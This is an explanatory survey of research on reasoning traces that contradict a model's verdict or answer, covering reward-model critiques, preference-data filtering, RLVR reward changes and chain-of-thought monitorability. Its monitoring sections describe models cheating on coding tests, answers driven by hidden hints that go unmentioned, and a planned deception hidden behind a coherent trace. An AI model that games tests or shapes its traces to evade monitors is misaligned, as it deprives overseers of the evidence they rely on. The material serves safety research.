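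*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people gave reasons for their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with the human one, and a critique that differed too much counted as flawed. The paper puts the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques at 20–30% for mainstream models. The figure was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, an open model built for judging. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the paper describes the corresponding rate as "extremely low" for every model.

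They attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers. That is surely part of the reason, but the two tests also differ. In mathematics, Gemini compared a solution with a reference solution and judged whether the reasoning was valid. For preferences, the critique had to resemble what one annotator wrote. Under the annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators write a justification of one or two sentences, typically 10 to 50 words. That is too short to cover every valid reason, so a good critique that raises a different point can count as flawed.

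A critique can be flawed without contradicting itself. In one of the paper's examples, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The human critic prefers A because B contains historical errors. The model judges both factually correct, praises A's structure, and chooses A. Its critique is wrong about B, but the reasoning supports the choice, so it would pass a consistency check. A contradictory critique would have argued for B and then chosen A. Such a critique would rarely match the human reasons for preferring A, so almost all contradictory critiques should be among the flawed ones. The flawed share is therefore a rough upper limit on the contradictory share, which could be much lower.

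Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so it seems rare for these judges to give the human's reasons for preferring one response and then choose the other in the last line.

These results depend on the similarity measure, which the researchers checked on 49 hand-labelled critiques. When Gemini compared only the core arguments, it agreed with the labels on 45 of them (92%, with a 95% interval from about 81% to 97%). When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini agreed on 36 and GPT-4o-mini on 13, which is worse than chance. Asking a model whether a critique is sound evidently works much less well than comparing the critique with a person's reasons.

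### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned the same idea into a finer score. GPT-5 split each human justification from HelpSteer3 into separate, concrete reasons, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven of them. The model under test lists its own reasons before its verdict. Another language model then matches the two lists, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each reason may appear in only one match, so a single vague remark cannot count several times. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the model recovers:

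$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here N is the number of examples, H_k is the list of human reasons for example k, and S_k is the highest total score of any allowed matching.

One example concerns advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human gave four reasons: response A leaves out the product name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, as the human did. o3 recovered three of the four reasons, but o3-mini recovered none. It praised B for emoji, clear labels and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters in either response. Its rationale consistency is therefore 0%, but it did not contradict itself, because all its reasons support B.

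Across 19 models, the best scores were only around 0.4. Although o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower. A low score is hard to interpret by itself, because a second person would probably not give exactly the first person's reasons either. Each model can also give only five reasons, so it cannot score above 71% on a list of seven. Comparisons between models are more reliable. Replacing the matching model hardly changed the scores, and the ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing examples that other annotators had labelled (a rank correlation of 0.85).

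Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and these results don't show any pretence.

They also report that rationale consistency declined during outcome-only training. Multiplying the outcome reward by a score for matching the human reasons reversed the decline and raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%. A correct verdict with no matching reasons then gets no reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues use a milder version in which a correct verdict always gets a reward of 1 and a matching critique adds a bonus. Their training with the bonus consistently outperformed outcome-only training after about 70 steps. Because human reasons are expensive to collect, they also trained a second model to predict the reward where no human critique exists.

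### Verdicts that contradict their own reasons

Two other studies counted contradictions in judges directly. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for agents that operate phones and computers. The critic receives the task, the history, a screenshot and the agent's proposed action, then writes its reasons and answers Yes or No. During GRPO training, it sometimes wrote reasons that supported an action and then answered No.

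The researchers used word lists to measure whether the reasons agreed with the verdict. A program counts approving words in the reasons, such as "relevant" and "valid", and subtracts the number of disapproving ones, such as "incorrect" and "error". If the result is zero, a small language model decides whether the reasons are approving or disapproving. On 738 test cases, the reasons agreed with the verdict 90.51% of the time after ordinary GRPO, which leaves about 70 mismatches. Adding a small reward for agreement raised the rate to 99.59% and left about three mismatches. Accuracy was 65.31% with the extra reward and 66.12% without it, a difference of six cases.

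The 99.59% is less impressive than it looks because the same word-list rule supplied both the reward and the measurement. A critic can satisfy the rule by using approving words before a Yes. The rule also misreads some reasons that do support the click. For example, "this click corrects the earlier error" contains a disapproving word. The 90.51% is also subject to these misreadings, but the rule did not supply the reward in that case, so it is the more useful figure.

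In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO to write a reasoning trace and then predict which of two generated images people prefer. A second, frozen instruction-tuned model, which they call the listener, receives the prompt, the images and the trace with the final answer removed, then gives its own scores for the two images.

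The distance between the two models' scores measures their disagreement. If the trained model gives the images 0.9 and 0.1 and the listener gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.28. If the listener instead gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is 0.99. On the ImageReward test set, the trained model's accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew.

Gambashidze and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy as a sign that the model's reasoning and decision do not match, but some of the fall would occur without any contradiction. If two judges work independently, and one is right 67% of the time and the other 55% (about the accuracies of the trained and untrained models on this test), the better judge is right 71% of the time when they agree and 62% when they disagree. Hard image pairs would widen the gap. Disagreement with a listener is a reasonable warning that a verdict may be wrong, but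 it does not show whether the trace contradicts the verdict or the question is difficult.

They also used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to test more directly whether the final answer contradicted the reasoning. On 5,139 image pairs about which people largely agreed, it flagged a contradiction in 10.1% of the trained model's responses. Adding the listener to the reward, as a bonus that grows with its confidence in the correct image, lowered the rate to 8.3%. That is about 90 fewer responses, a modest drop but more than chance would explain.

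Their most informative experiment replaced each trace with the sentence "I have finished thinking."

| Model | Accuracy with its trace | Accuracy with the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 72% | 73% |
| GRPO with the listener | 76% | 70% |

Each figure has a margin of 1.2 points. The ordinary model did just as well without its trace, so the trace contributed nothing measurable to its accuracy. This helps explain why such a model sometimes argues for one image and picks the other. The model trained with the listener lost six points without its trace, so it had come to depend on it.

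Both studies report contradictions as a share of all verdicts. Even if every contradiction came with a correct verdict, only about 14% of correct verdicts would involve one in either study (9.49 / 66.12 for the interface critic and 10.1 / 72 for the image model). The tasks differ from HelpSteer3, but these limits are consistent with the view that most flawed critiques still agree with their verdicts.

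### Dropping, re-pairing and ranking

Once a detector has flagged the contradictory responses in a stored set, developers can handle them in three ways. The simplest is to drop every pair whose chosen trace is contradictory. Re-pairing keeps the prompt but replaces the contradictory response with another sample. Ranking makes a new pair from two responses with correct answers, with the consistent one as chosen and the contradictory one as rejected. Only ranking directly teaches the model to prefer consistent reasoning when both answers are correct.

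CREST, an early method for dropping traces, comes from *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024). The model writes 16 traces for each multiple-choice question. It then uses each trace to answer one follow-up question per option, which asks whether that option is correct. A trace's score is the number of follow-up questions the model answers correctly with it. For fine-tuning, CREST keeps traces that led to the right original answer and to at most t wrong follow-up answers.

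On Llama 3 8B, the accuracies were as follows. ReClor tests logical reasoning, ARC-Challenge school science, and CSQA common sense.

| Training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces with a right answer | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Only traces that pass the filter | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Filter, then preference training | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |

The filter helped on all three tests, but probably not by removing contradictions. Suppose A is correct, the trace argues for B, and the final answer is A. A model that follows the trace will wrongly reject A, wrongly accept B, and rightly reject C and D, so the trace fails two follow-up questions. The best value of t was 2 on ARC-Challenge and CSQA and 3 on ReClor, and at those settings the filter keeps this trace. It removes traces that do even worse, such as confused ones. The scores on CSQA, which has five options,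 support this arithmetic. About 60% of traces with a wrong final answer scored exactly three out of five, as a trace that argues for one wrong option should.

Removing contradictions this way requires setting t below 2, which discards much more data. With t = 0, the filter kept 42% of all generated traces on CSQA and 74% on ARC-Challenge.

ReasonGRM, a reward model from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, keeps one trace per question. The pipeline samples several critiques, discards those with a wrong verdict, and picks the one with the highest R*:

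$$R^* = \left(\text{mean probability of the trace tokens}\right) \times \left(\text{mean probability of the verdict tokens}\right)$$

The second factor should be low when the verdict does not follow from the trace. But the easily predicted brackets around the verdict letter raise the mean, as in the likelihood test from *GRPO-CARE*. With 0.40 for the letter and 0.99 for each of two bracket tokens, the mean is 0.79. If the critique is fluent, with a mean of 0.90, R* is 0.71. A sound but less predictable critique with a mean of 0.70, followed by a verdict with a mean of 0.99, gets 0.69 and ranks lower. The scoring model has also had outcome-only training, so it may give contradictory verdicts a high probability.

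Chen, Gao and colleagues compared choosing critiques by R* with choosing at random among those with right verdicts. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, choosing by R* raised the score from 81.85 to 82.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 84.12 to 84.92 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 88.81 to 89.62 for Qwen2.5-14B. Training on randomly chosen critiques had already raised the untrained models' scores by between 4 and 11 points. Choosing by R* takes little compute and seems to help a little, but it is a weak filter for contradictions.

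**Re-pairing.** A later rule, from *CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what is needed. *CoME* trains an agent that operates phone apps. Before each action, the agent summarises the screen, plans a subtask and decides what to do. A separately trained model estimates the probability of the correct action before and after reading each stage's output. The stage's information gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. If a stage lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, its gain is log(0.1 / 0.5), or about −1.6.

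The chosen response must end in the correct action, and all three stages must have a positive gain. If the agent decides to open the settings but then presses the back button, which happens to be correct, the decision stage should have a negative gain, so the response cannot be chosen. The qualifying response with the highest combined score for gain and accuracy is chosen. With pairs built this way, 66.98% of actions were correct on AITZ and 72.61% on AMEX, two sets of phone tasks, compared with 65.37% and 70.20% for pairs built from outcomes alone. Accuracy on typing and key presses in AITZ fell slightly.

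Rejected examples need the same care. In *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024) use a judge model to score every explanation. When a prompt has both right and wrong answers, they choose the right answer with the best explanation and reject a wrong answer only if its explanation scored lower. A sound explanation that ends in a slip can also get the top score, in which case it cannot become the rejected example. If the slip is only in the last line, a team could also correct that line and use the response as a chosen example.

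When every sampled answer to a prompt is right, outcome labels yield no preference pairs. Villa-Arenas and colleagues rank these responses by explanation quality. On all four of their datasets, their full method produced better explanations than ranking by judge scores alone, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

CREST's preference stage mixes pairs that rank right answers above wrong ones with pairs that rank traces by their follow-up scores. In the second kind, a consistent trace that passes all four questions beats the contradictory trace that passes two. On ReClor, the best mixture took 60% of its pairs from follow-up scores. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the reasoning on 100 questions. Training on outcome pairs alone raised the rating for correctness from 3.28 to 3.41 but lowered the rating for robustness, which includes freedom from contradictions, from 2.92 to 2.81.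 The mixture raised both, to 3.51 and 2.95. The differences and the sample are small, but the drop in robustness is to be expected from pairs chosen without regard to the trace.

CoME gives the clearest evidence for ranking. Its rule reached 65.93% on AITZ using only pairs of a right and a wrong response. Adding pairs of two right responses raised this to 66.98%. If the runs are otherwise comparable, those 1.05 points are about two thirds of the gain over outcome-built pairs.

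**Writing new traces.** When a prompt has no acceptable response to choose, a model can write a new trace. Villa-Arenas and colleagues give a model the right answer and ask it to argue for that answer when every sampled answer is wrong. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, do this on a much larger scale. They trained a model on about 40,500 human-explained preferences to justify a given label, then had it write reasons for a million labelled pairs and for further pairs labelled by their reward model. They sample several justifications and prefer those that are likely for that pair but unlikely in general, which filters out stock phrases.

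Reasons written after the label will nearly always agree with it, even when the label is wrong, so a low contradiction rate in such data is not evidence of its quality. Training on these reasons can still produce good judges. The 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled preferences. In CoME, by contrast, adding pairs whose chosen response was the reasoning supplied with the dataset lowered accuracy from 65.93% to 64.07%. Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in style between that reasoning and the model's own.

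### What a filter does to 10,000 pairs

Suppose a team filters a set of 10,000 preference pairs in which 10% of the chosen responses are contradictory. The filter is as accurate as Cao and colleagues found their classifier to be in mathematics, so it catches 75.7% of inconsistent traces and passes 86.1% of consistent ones. The team drops every pair whose chosen response the filter flags.

| Chosen response | Removed | Kept | Total |
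|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 757 | 243 | 1,000 |
| Consistent | 1,251 | 7,749 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,008 | 7,992 | 10,000 |

The filter removes five good pairs for every three contradictory ones, but it keeps four fifths of the data and cuts the contradictory share from 10% to 3.0%. That loss is acceptable when data are plentiful. With the rates for visual puzzles (97.5% and 97.1%), the filter would remove 975 pairs correctly and 261 wrongly, and 0.3% of the remaining pairs would be contradictory.

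If the true share were only 2%, the mathematics filter would correctly remove 151 pairs and wrongly remove 1,362, or about nine good pairs for each bad one. A team could then have people read the 1,513 flagged responses, or leave the set unfiltered.

Re-pairing recovers some of the lost pairs. If 1,600 of the 2,008 flagged responses can be replaced with another correct answer to the same prompt that passes the filter, the set will have 9,592 pairs. About 3% of the replacements will also be contradictory if the affected prompts are no worse than the rest.

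Ranking puts more weight on the filter. If the team makes 1,600 new pairs, with the replacement as chosen and the flagged response as rejected, they divide like this:

| Chosen | Rejected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | contradictory | 585 |
| consistent | consistent | 967 |
| contradictory | contradictory | 18 |
| contradictory | consistent | 30 |

Only 37% of the pairs show the intended contrast. Most of the others rank one good response above another for no reason. If the filter's mistakes were random, this would mainly add noise, but detectors tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. If a detector mistakes late corrections for contradictions, many responses with late corrections would be rejected, and the model would learn to stop correcting itself. Dropping flagged responses can work with a mediocre filter, since a false flag only removes a usable response. Flagged responses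 should be ranked below others only once people have confirmed the flags or the filter is about as good as the one for puzzles.

Filtering the rejected side as well discards many clean pairs. If 20% of the rejected responses are inconsistent, independently of the chosen ones, then 28% of pairs have a fault on at least one side. If the team drops every pair in which the filter flags either response, it removes 2,244 faulty pairs and 1,862 clean ones. About 9% of the remaining 5,893 pairs still have a fault.

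Dropping pairs also changes which problems the model learns from. In the earlier example with 900 ordinary and 100 hard problems, this filter would remove about 16% of the pairs from the ordinary problems and 45% from the hard ones. Re-pairing cannot replace the pairs lost from the hard problems, because each of those problems had only one correct response. The team would have to sample more responses to them.

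## What contradictory traces do to monitoring

Besides using traces for training, developers read them to catch cheating when a model's output looks harmless. For example, a model can write code that passes a test without solving the task, and its trace may reveal the plan. A person or model that reads traces for this purpose is called a monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI calls monitorable traces an important part of its safety strategy.

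A monitor needs to be able to predict the model's output from the trace and see what influenced that output. A contradictory trace leads the monitor to predict the wrong output, because someone who reads a derivation of −11 will not expect the model to answer 10. If the trace only omits an influence, the monitor can still predict the output but can't see that influence.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) turns the need for prediction into a formal condition. With X for the prompt, Z for the trace and O for the output, reading the trace can help a monitor only if

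$$I(O; Z \mid X) > 0$$

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and the final answer contradicts the trace in a random fraction ε of responses. The trace then carries 1 bit of information about the answer when ε is 0, 0.53 bits when ε is 10%, and none when ε is 50%. A contradiction rate of 10% therefore removes almost half the information, although a monitor that trusts the trace still predicts nine out of ten answers correctly. These figures rest on simple assumptions, and real monitors may lose more or less.

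The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the information may concern something the monitor isn't looking for. A contradiction can also affect only a detail that the monitor doesn't need. Suppose a model writes in its trace that it will tamper with a test and set a time limit of 30 seconds, but its code sets 60. The trace is wrong about the time limit but still reveals the tampering.

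### How researchers measure monitorability

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) define monitorability as how reliably a monitor can infer a property of interest from the trace. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. They distinguish it from faithfulness, since a trace can contain useful evidence without explaining how the model reached its answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) use the term more strictly, for traces that also reflect the model's internal computation.

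Both papers build on tests that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2025. There are three types:

- **Intervention tests** add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect its influence on the answer.
- **Process tests** take correct answers and ask whether the monitor can find a valid solution path in the trace.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to detect a property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

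A contradiction between a trace's reasoning and its correct final answer should lower the process score. For example, if the reasoning derives −11 but the final answer is 10, the trace contains no valid derivation of 10. The contradiction affects an outcome-property test only if the property depends on the conclusion the model abandoned, which here is −11.

In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of these tests, the monitor does not see the final answer, so it cannot detect a contradiction. The derivation of −11 looks ordinary on its own, and a monitor can treat the mismatch as evidence only if it also sees the output of 10.

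The usual score for intervention tests is called g-mean². Let p₁ be the share of runs with the hint that end in the hinted answer, and p₀ the same share without the hint. Let t be the share of hinted answers, in runs with the hint, for which the monitor detects the hint's influence. The score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\!\left(1, \frac{t}{R}\right)\sqrt{n_1 n_0}, \qquad R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

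The factors n₁ and n₀ measure how rarely the monitor raises false alarms. The first, n₁, is the share of runs the monitor correctly passes when the model saw the hint but gave another answer, and n₀ is the share it correctly passes when there was no hint.

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 40 of 100 runs with the hint and 10 of 100 without it, so R is 0.75. If the monitor flags 24 of the 40, t is 0.6 and t/R is 0.8. With n₁ = 0.95 and n₀ = 0.99, the score is 0.78.

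Fu and colleagues prove that this calculation is optimistic. In the example, the hint may have caused only 30 of the 40 answers, and the score is calculated as if all 24 flags fell on those 30. If 10 flags fall on answers that the model would have given anyway, the monitor has caught only 14 of the 30, and the score drops to 0.45. On one task, training raised the optimistic version of their score by 12.45 points and lowered the pessimistic version by 6.22.

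### What RLVR does to the score

Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with GRPO for 800 steps. The reward covered only task success and format. Averaged over the two models, g-mean² changed as follows:

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
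| All four kinds of data | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column uses the best early checkpoint, so it probably includes some luck. Even so, outcome rewards alone evidently don't have to make traces less monitorable. The gains were not consistently related to accuracy. They were much smaller after training on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones. The average score reached only 0.21 with hard problems, compared with 0.39 with easy ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of rewards on hard problems.

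One experiment comes close to measuring the link between contradiction and monitorability by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and checking whether the model's final answer changes with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that depended more on the altered trace tended to have a higher g-mean² on most tasks. The relation was less regular for the smaller model. This supports the idea that consistent models are easier to monitor, but it is a correlation between checkpoints. The altered traces came from a stronger model, so they may not resemble the contradictions a model produces on its own.

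Xiong and colleagues' measurements of attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes, suggest the opposite. Higher scores were associated with more attention to the prompt but less attention from the answer to the trace. They warn of a "false sense of monitorability" because a model could mention the hint in its trace and still take its answer directly from the prompt.

Results from models this small may not carry over to the largest ones. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a system card passage in which OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models. Monitorability there means how much incriminating information the traces contain, so the decline is not evidence that Astra contradicts itself more often.

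### Whether the trace matters to the answer

A contradiction between a trace and its answer is easier to understand if the trace had little influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces one measure of this influence and another of whether a reader can get an answer from the trace.

To compute the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the trace after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. With p_T for the probability after the full trace of T tokens, the score is

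$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability is 0.1 in the first half of the trace and 0.9 in the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms. If it is 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0, because the model's answer was already set before it wrote any reasoning.

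Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is measured by first deleting the model's answer wherever it appears in the trace. A verifier, gpt-4o-mini, then works out an answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ.

Neither score detects contradictions. If a trace derives −11 and the model boxes 10, the verifier will probably return −11 both times, giving an SR of 1. A consistent trace is at a disadvantage because the deletion removes its conclusion. CIR is low if the model favoured 10 from the start. But if the trace lowered the probability of 10 from 0.6 to 0.1 and the model still wrote 10, CIR would be fairly high, because it doesn't depend on whether the trace argued for or against the answer.

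Yu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and one Llama model. None of the models had previously been through RLVR. They used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of over 100 automatically scored puzzle and reasoning tasks, and chose ones on which the 3-billion-parameter model started with middling accuracy. Their main results are for that model.

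RLVR raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Gains in accuracy had no significant correlation with gains in CIR (0.17). The correlation with gains in SR was stronger (0.57), but it came largely from tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and their intersection. But on a task that required rotating, mirroring and cropping a matrix, its traces shrank to general plans without intermediate matrices, even as it became more accurate.

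Yu and colleagues trained a second version of the model to answer without reasoning, to check whether the model needed its traces. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the version with reasoning was on average about 5 points less accurate than the version without. On tasks where at least one score was high, the version with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. The low scores therefore identify traces that contribute little, and a monitor who took such a trace for the source of the answer would be mistaken.

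SR is less convincing as a measure of what a monitor can learn, because a monitor normally has the question as well as the trace. A trace that reads "swap the first two rows" is useless without the matrix in the question. A low SR can therefore mean that the trace doesn't repeat the question rather than that it is vague.

Both scores improved when the model first saw a few good traces. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, before RLVR. The approximate scores at the end of RLVR were:

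| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. The model could evidently use reasoning on these tasks, but outcome rewards alone had not led it to do so.

Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward also worked and didn't require expert traces. With either score at a weight of 1.0, both scores generally rose and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also measured a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and it improved too. On tasks where the model started with almost no right answers, the extra rewards did not reliably raise accuracy.

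These experiments measured properties that monitors depend on but did not include a monitor. Whether a higher CIR or SR helps anyone catch misbehaviour is still untested.

### Answer thrashing

The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published with the model's release, includes a training transcript with an unusually visible contradiction. The model has to find the area of a triangle. It works out that the area is 24, writes 48, notices the mistake and writes 48 again. It then writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its final response, it derives S = 24 once more but gives 48 as the boxed answer. Anthropic calls this oscillation between two answers "answer thrashing".

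The correct answer was 24, but a wrong training label gave the higher reward to 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels. It concluded that the model had memorised the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with its correct reasoning.

Two analyses of the model's internals supported this. An attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, linked the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. A tool that describes internal activations in words produced the explanation "the standard answer is 48". Anthropic could therefore identify a cause, which is rare for a contradictory response, though the evidence comes from a single transcript.

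When a label is wrong, an outcome reward is withheld from the correct answers it is meant to encourage. If a problem is wrongly labelled 48, a model that reasons correctly and reports its result gets no reward, but one that reasons correctly and then writes 48 is rewarded. Contradictions can therefore help find bad labels. If many rewarded responses to one problem derive the same answer and then give a different one, someone should check the label before blaming the model.

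Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, revises the explanation. Thrashing also occurred on text such as variable names in code, where no answer label could be responsible. Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause it. The estimated frequency was on the order of 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% lower than for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the right response, but occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic expects thrashing to be rare outside training for both models.

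Thrashing is rare in these models, but contradictions may be more common. A response counts as thrashing only if the model identifies the conflict and struggles with it, so the rate excludes cases where a model derives 24 and writes 48 without comment.

The triangle transcript is easy to monitor because, before its final response, the model writes in capital letters that it will type 48. A monitor reading the trace can therefore predict the output, even though the output contradicts the calculation. Activity inside the model is a less specific signal. In Opus 4.6, a feature related to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. If thrashing occurred in about 0.03% of episodes, as the later comparison implies, then at most one in fifteen of the episodes where the feature was active involved thrashing.

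### When a contradiction is a useful warning

Hint tests show why a contradiction may be better for a monitor than a coherent trace. Xiong and colleagues add a misleading line to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours B, that leaked grading code accepts only B, or that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the model then answers B, the monitor looks for signs that the hint caused the answer. Their instructions require the trace to mention the hint explicitly.

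Suppose the model would have answered C without the hint. Its trace can then take at least three forms:

| Trace before the answer B | Monitor looking for the hint | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for C, then adopts B and cites the hint | detects the influence | passes |
| Argues for C and never mentions the hint | misses it | flags a contradiction |
| Argues for B and never mentions the hint | misses it | passes |

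A reader can tell from the mismatch in the middle trace that something other than the written argument decided the answer, but not what it was. The last trace has no mismatch, so there can be many hidden influences even when the contradiction rate is low.

Xiong and colleagues do not report how the missed cases divide between these two kinds of trace. That split would show how much a consistency check adds to an ordinary monitor, and any team that runs hint tests could calculate it from responses it already has. Hint tests also reveal little about a model that ignores hints. Xiong and colleagues leave out test sets on which the hint changed fewer than 5% of answers.

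There is better evidence that contradictions warn of wrong answers. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that inconsistent traces could act as "canaries", since they found more of them when the final answer was wrong. Their figures make it possible to calculate how much a flag is worth:

| Model and language | Wrong answers overall | Wrong answers among flagged responses | Share of wrong answers flagged |
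|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, English | 13% | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Hindi | 19% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Korean | 20% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking, English | 12% | 45% | 3% |

A flagged response from Llama 4 Scout in English is about four times as likely to be wrong as an average one, so it is worth checking. But the flags miss 89% of the model's wrong answers, and 97% of those from Qwen3-32B, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an answer is right. Some flags probably occur because the automated reader corrected a bad argument and reached the right answer. Those flags still point to wrong answers, but they reflect the reader's own answer to the question rather than a contradiction in the response.

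RLVR can make contradictions a stronger or a weaker warning of wrong answers. In Lin and colleagues' law model, contradictions were 3.6 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones before training, and 1.8 times as common afterwards. In their medical model, the ratio rose from 0.6 to 3.9. In Jia and colleagues' main run on image questions, it rose from 1.6 to 2.4. On Cao and colleagues' visual puzzles, an inconsistent trace did not make a wrong answer more likely, so flagging one would not have warned of an error. A team that wants to use contradictions as a warning needs to measure this ratio on its own model and task.

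Monitors usually look for misbehaviour rather than wrong answers, and a model that cheats on a test may still give the right answer. None of these studies measured whether contradictions are more common when a model cheats, deceives or deliberately underperforms, so the case for using contradictions to detect such behaviour is untested. That case is weakest for a model that plans its deception, because a trace that fits its answer would help hide the deception.

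Training against contradictions could also remove the warning without removing its cause. In the hint example, a model can become consistent by answering C, as its argument supports, or by learning to argue for B. Both pass a consistency check, but the second leaves the monitor with less evidence than before.

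## Changing the reward so that contradictory traces earn less

In RLVR the model writes new responses at every step, so developers can't clean the training data beforehand and have to change the reward instead. In the group of eight responses worked through earlier, responses 1 to 3 reach the correct answer through sound reasoning. Response 4 derives −11 but boxes the correct answer, 10, while response 5 derives 10 but boxes −11. Responses 6 to 8 follow flawed reasoning to a wrong answer. An outcome reward gives the first four responses an advantage of +1 and the other four −1.

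A better reward would lower the advantage of response 4 without penalizing the derivation in response 5, which is as good as those in responses 1 to 3. Most published methods address response 4, but several make things worse for response 5.

### Scoring every response for consistency

The most direct change is to add a consistency score to the task reward. Cao and colleagues take this score from their entailment classifier, which estimates the probability p that the trace supports the final answer. A team could simply add p to the task reward and let GRPO normalise the sum. Their method, CORA, normalises the two parts separately and then combines them:

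$$\hat{A}_i = \alpha\,\frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} + \beta\,\frac{p_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here r is the task reward (correctness plus a small reward for format), and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within the group. The weight α is 1, and β is 0.05 or 0.5 depending on the dataset.

Suppose the classifier gives responses 4 and 5 a score of 0 and the other six a score of 1. The advantages are then:

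| Response | Outcome only | Simple sum | Separate, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (sound, right) | +1 | +1.13 | +1.29 |
| 4 (contradictory, right) | +1 | −0.38 | +0.13 |
| 5 (contradictory, wrong) | −1 | −1.89 | −1.87 |
| 6, 7, 8 (consistent, wrong) | −1 | −0.38 | −0.71 |

With the simple sum, a right answer with contradictory reasoning gets no more reward than a wrong answer with consistent reasoning. Both versions penalize response 5 the most because it is both wrong and inconsistent. The slip in its last line warrants that penalty, but the penalty also applies unfairly to the sound derivation before it.

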